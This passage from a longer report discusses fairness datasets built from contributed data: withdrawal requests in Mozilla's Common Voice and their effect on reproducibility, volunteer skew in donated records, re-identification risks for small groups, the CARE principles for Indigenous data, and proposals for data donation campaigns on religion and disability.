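People who give data about themselves may later want it removed. FHIBE's participants can request this at any time, according to PhoneWorld's *Sony AI Launches FHIBE*. This right conflicts with versioning, which is meant to let other researchers retrieve the exact data a paper used.

Common Voice shows how withdrawal works in practice:

1. A contributor asks Mozilla to delete their recordings. They have to do this before deleting their profile, since Mozilla otherwise can't tell which recordings are theirs. Mozilla also warns that it may not be able to honour every request.
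2. The next release leaves the recordings out.
3. Mozilla emails the identifiers of the deleted contributors to people who have already downloaded the data. Digital Public Goods Alliance notes that it keeps a list of downloaders for this reason.
4. Those people are supposed to remove the recordings from their own copies.

The last step depends on goodwill. Osman asked about one of these emails on Mozilla's forum, in *Regarding the email on Deletion Request*, and another user described filtering out the identifiers. That user's published count showed that, among 1,336 downloaded datasets, the deletions affected five languages and at most 189 recordings in any one version.

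Deleting a few dozen clips hardly matters for a whole language, but it can matter for a small group. Suppose a benchmark includes 20 people from a minority, and two of them withdraw. If Method 1 had classified both correctly and Method 2 had classified both incorrectly, their withdrawal could change which method scores higher for that group.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
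| Method 2 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

A researcher who repeats the comparison on the new version gets the opposite ranking. Without the old version, they can't tell whether the original paper contained a mistake or the data changed.

Mozilla once removed old versions of Common Voice from its website, then restored them because sending them out by email had not worked well (Mozilla Common Voice, *Need an old version of the dataset?*). They later disappeared again. In *How to download common_voice_9.0 dataset?*, vanhuy.tran wanted a version from 2022 to follow a tutorial. The reply was that Mozilla distributes only the latest version because deletion requests are legally binding. Researchers and teachers can ask Mozilla for a link to an older version but should not release any model trained on it.

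This compromise doesn't fully satisfy either side. If the old files still contain the deleted recordings, researchers who obtain a link receive data that its owners asked Mozilla to remove. If Mozilla removes those recordings first, the researchers don't get the original data.

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) points out that traces of a dataset remain in any model trained on it, so deleting withdrawn data does not undo its influence on models already trained on it.

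Stewards can reduce the damage to reproducibility without refusing withdrawals. They can number each release, state how many people have left each group since the last one, and rerun the published methods on the current version. Papers can report the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, and these counts remain available after the underlying rows are deleted. An old experiment can be repeated exactly, though, only if someone keeps the old data.

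### Do institutions leave gaps that only people can fill?

The case for community-contributed data has three premises. Existing institutions leave gaps in the data, the people concerned can fill them, and the data they contribute is good enough to use.

There is strong evidence for the gaps, from the missing religion columns to the lack of any known public file on rejected loan applicants in Kenya. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why companies are unlikely to fill them. Lawyers usually advise companies not to collect sensitive data unless the law requires it. Not checking for discrimination can also be safer, because a company that finds it in its own records may face legal liability if it has no plan to correct it.

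Gaps in demographic data can hide harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but it was often missing from state and local data, so the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people went largely unseen until the data improved.

Donation may not be the best remedy. A law requiring every lender to record applicants' religion would cover people who would never volunteer that information, much as American mortgage data covers race. The COVID example supports such a requirement at least as well as it supports donation, because clinics and states didn't record what the government had asked for.

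Compulsory collection is also dangerous, especially for a minority that distrusts the state. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that, in the worst cases, governments can use such data to decide whom to detain or deport. Donation lets each person decide whether to take that risk. Donation is therefore most useful where a government refuses to collect the data or people have good reason to distrust that government.

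### Can the people concerned fill them?

Te Hiku's ten-day recording drive and the growth of the Pashto speech dataset are the best evidence that communities can produce data on their own. Neither community had to persuade a government or buy recordings from a company.

Andrus and Villeneuve compare self-reported labels with labels assigned by someone else and labels guessed statistically. They expect self-reports to be the most accurate but also the sparsest, because many people won't share sensitive attributes without an incentive or a belief in the purpose. Consistent with this, 78% of speakers in the English part of Common Voice did not state a gender.

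Volunteers also do a large amount of unpaid work. At $28 an hour, the lowest rate in Community Alignment, the 38,932 hours in Common Voice would have cost about $1.1 million, without counting the time spent checking clips or collecting sentences. Mozilla releases the data under a licence that allows any company, including the largest technology companies, to use it for free. Many contributors may think this a fair exchange if the result is software that understands their language.

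Unpaid work also favours people with spare time, a good internet connection and a quiet room. Payment helps, but the Community Alignment figures show that it doesn't ensure a representative group.

Tabular data poses a more basic difficulty, because people may not have all the features, protected attributes and outcomes that a fairness table needs. Someone who reads a sentence aloud supplies everything a speech dataset needs, because the sentence is the correct transcript. Rejected loan applicants know their own religion and the bank's decision, but they don't usually know which features the bank used or how it scored them. In the EU, they can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, then donate it with their religion added. This would get around the problem that a lender can't pass such data on to researchers.

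### Is the result good enough to use?

Volunteer skew is a much smaller problem for testing a speech recogniser than for measuring discrimination. Even if Common Voice has too few women, a tester can still report a separate error rate for them. The women who volunteer may speak more clearly than others, but being misunderstood by the software was not why they volunteered.

When a dataset records decisions, the outcome of a decision can influence who contributes their data. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from a religious minority and 60% of everyone else. A campaign then asks applicants to donate their records. Among most applicants, one in 20 donates, but refused applicants from the minority suspect discrimination, and one in 10 of them donates.

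| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 600 |
| Refused | 400 | 400 |
| Approved people who donate | 30 | 30 |
| Refused people who donate | 40 | 20 |
| Approval rate in the donated data | 43% | 60% |

The donated data shows a 17-point gap that doesn't exist. Donations could also hide a real gap, for instance if refused applicants were ashamed and didn't contribute their data.

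More donors would not help if they came forward in the same proportions. Weighting has the same limit here as in the Census Bureau's surveys. Correcting the data by weighting would require the bank's true approval rate for each group, which is what the project set out to find.

Volunteer skew is a practical problem even in large medical studies run by experts. UK Biobank, which holds health records and questionnaire answers from about 500,000 people, invited roughly nine million. Fewer than 6% joined, and they tended to live in less deprived areas than the people who did not. Some patterns, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer, probably hold despite the skew, but simple rates, such as the share of people with a disease, may differ from those in the wider population.

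Donated records can show that a fairness problem exists, for example if a bank accepts one applicant and refuses another whose file is nearly identical apart from religion. Researchers can also use them to test whether a debiasing method copes with several small groups. But donated records are poor evidence for the size of a gap, so a paper that reports a demographic parity difference from them should explain how people came to take part.

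### The risks of disclosing a protected attribute

People who provide data about themselves take on risks that people in an ordinary benchmark may not face. Andrus and Villeneuve list three for individuals: losing privacy, being miscategorized, and having their data used for purposes they did not expect.

The people whose data a collection most lacks are also the easiest to re-identify. Suppose a district has 10,000 adults and 2% of them belong to a certain religion. If 2% of those 200 people have a particular disability, four people are left, about two of them women. A table that lists district, religion, disability and sex may therefore narrow a donor down to one of two people, even without a name.

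Recordings and photographs are even harder to disguise. The English part of Common Voice includes voice clips from 11 speakers who gave their gender as transgender, along with their age and accent if they stated them. Mozilla forbids users to work out who the speakers are, but a user who does so may never be caught. A speaker's language can also reveal their ethnicity, even if no other column records it.

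Demographic data can be misused even if it never leaks. Andrus and Villeneuve note that direct discrimination remains fairly common in hiring, advertising and pricing, partly because it is hard to prove in individual cases. A list of people by religion or disability could help someone discriminate as easily as it could help a researcher detect discrimination. Some methods measure fairness without exposing individual records, but they are experimental and few organisations use them.

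Some risks of data donation fall on the whole group, including members who never took part. A dataset can spread a crude idea of what it means to belong to the group, and the people who design it gain influence over what counts as unfair treatment. Collecting data in the name of fairness may also make surveillance more acceptable. An individual donor's consent doesn't settle whether these risks are acceptable, because the donor can't consent for the rest of the group.

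### Control over the data and the CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have developed the best-known response to the problem of group consent. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous data in 2019:

- Collective benefit: the people should gain from the use of the data.
- Authority to control: they should be able to decide how others collect and use it.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should show how it supports the people.
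- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

The CARE principles respond to an earlier set called FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which is unrelated to fairness between groups. FAIR aims to make data easy to share. CARE also addresses who decides on the sharing and who benefits.

The Pima Diabetes table, which FairGround left out, describes Native American women. Machine learning courses have used it for decades as a convenient exercise. Under CARE, the community would have had a say in whether it was used this way.

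Te Hiku's licence came earlier but puts similar ideas into practice. Common Voice began with open release, but some of its data now falls between the two approaches. Version 24.0 came with two datasets for Dholuo, a Kenyan language, one under Mozilla's usual open licence and the other under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which was written with African data in mind. Mozilla Data Collective, the platform that distributes both, lets contributors keep ownership, write their own licence and restrict who can download the data.

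Community control makes some fairness research harder. A steward can refuse access to a researcher who wants to study an uncomfortable question, such as whether a service treats women within the community worse. It may also be unclear who speaks for the community, and some members may want to share their data when their representatives don't. Collections such as FairGround leave out restricted data, so the people with the strongest protection might stay missing from the standard experiments.

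A steward can avoid some of this by running the experiments itself. Researchers would send in their code and receive only the error rates for each group, with ranges for small groups. Te Hiku or a similar organisation could then contribute results without sharing its data. This requires money and technical staff, and a shortage of these made Te Hiku wary of open release.

### Data donation on religion and disability

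Simson and colleagues call for data donation campaigns and citizen science projects to collect the protected attributes that fairness datasets lack, such as religion and disability. They say such a project needs an ethical review, advertising through trusted organisations, meaningful consent and a system for controlling access.

No fairness table in common use seems to have come from a campaign like this. A few projects have tried parts of it:

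| Project | What people gave | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Health records and questionnaires, including questions on disability | Decisions such as loans or hiring |
| OpenSCHUFA, Germany, 2018 | Copies of their own credit reports | Religion and disability, and an open dataset |
| The drug consumption survey in FairGround | Answers about themselves in an online questionnaire | Religion, disability and a broad mix of countries |

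OpenSCHUFA is the closest to what Simson and colleagues have in mind. The campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany wanted to examine Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau, whose scoring method is secret. Anyone in Germany can request their own report, so the campaign asked people to request theirs and donate it. A few thousand did, and journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the reports. Because the donors were not a representative sample, the project could find odd individual scores but could not establish how Schufa treats the population as a whole.

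A similar campaign on religion would need many participants. It would take about 740 people in each group to estimate the difference between two groups' approval rates to within five percentage points, when both rates are around 60%. If 3,000 people took part and 5% belonged to the minority, only 150 people would come from that group. Recruiting through mosques, temples or disability organisations would raise that number and might increase trust, but it would also favour members who are active in those organisations.

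The survey results from Community Alignment suggest another way to collect this data. A polling company could ask a representative sample about their religion, any disability, and whether a bank or employer had turned them down in the past year. The answers would depend on memory and would not include the features the bank used. But the sample would not be limited to people who came forward because they had been refused, which removes the worst distortion in the invented bank example. The company could then ask respondents to donate their records, and use the survey answers to compare those who agreed with those who declined.

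Simson and colleagues also suggest semi-synthetic datasets, which combine real records with artificial values so that no one has to reveal a sensitive attribute. A researcher could take real loan records and assign a religion to each person at random, in realistic proportions. The researcher could then test whether a method can handle a group that makes up 2% of the data, but could not learn how banks treat Muslims, because the assigned religions would be unrelated to the loan outcomes.
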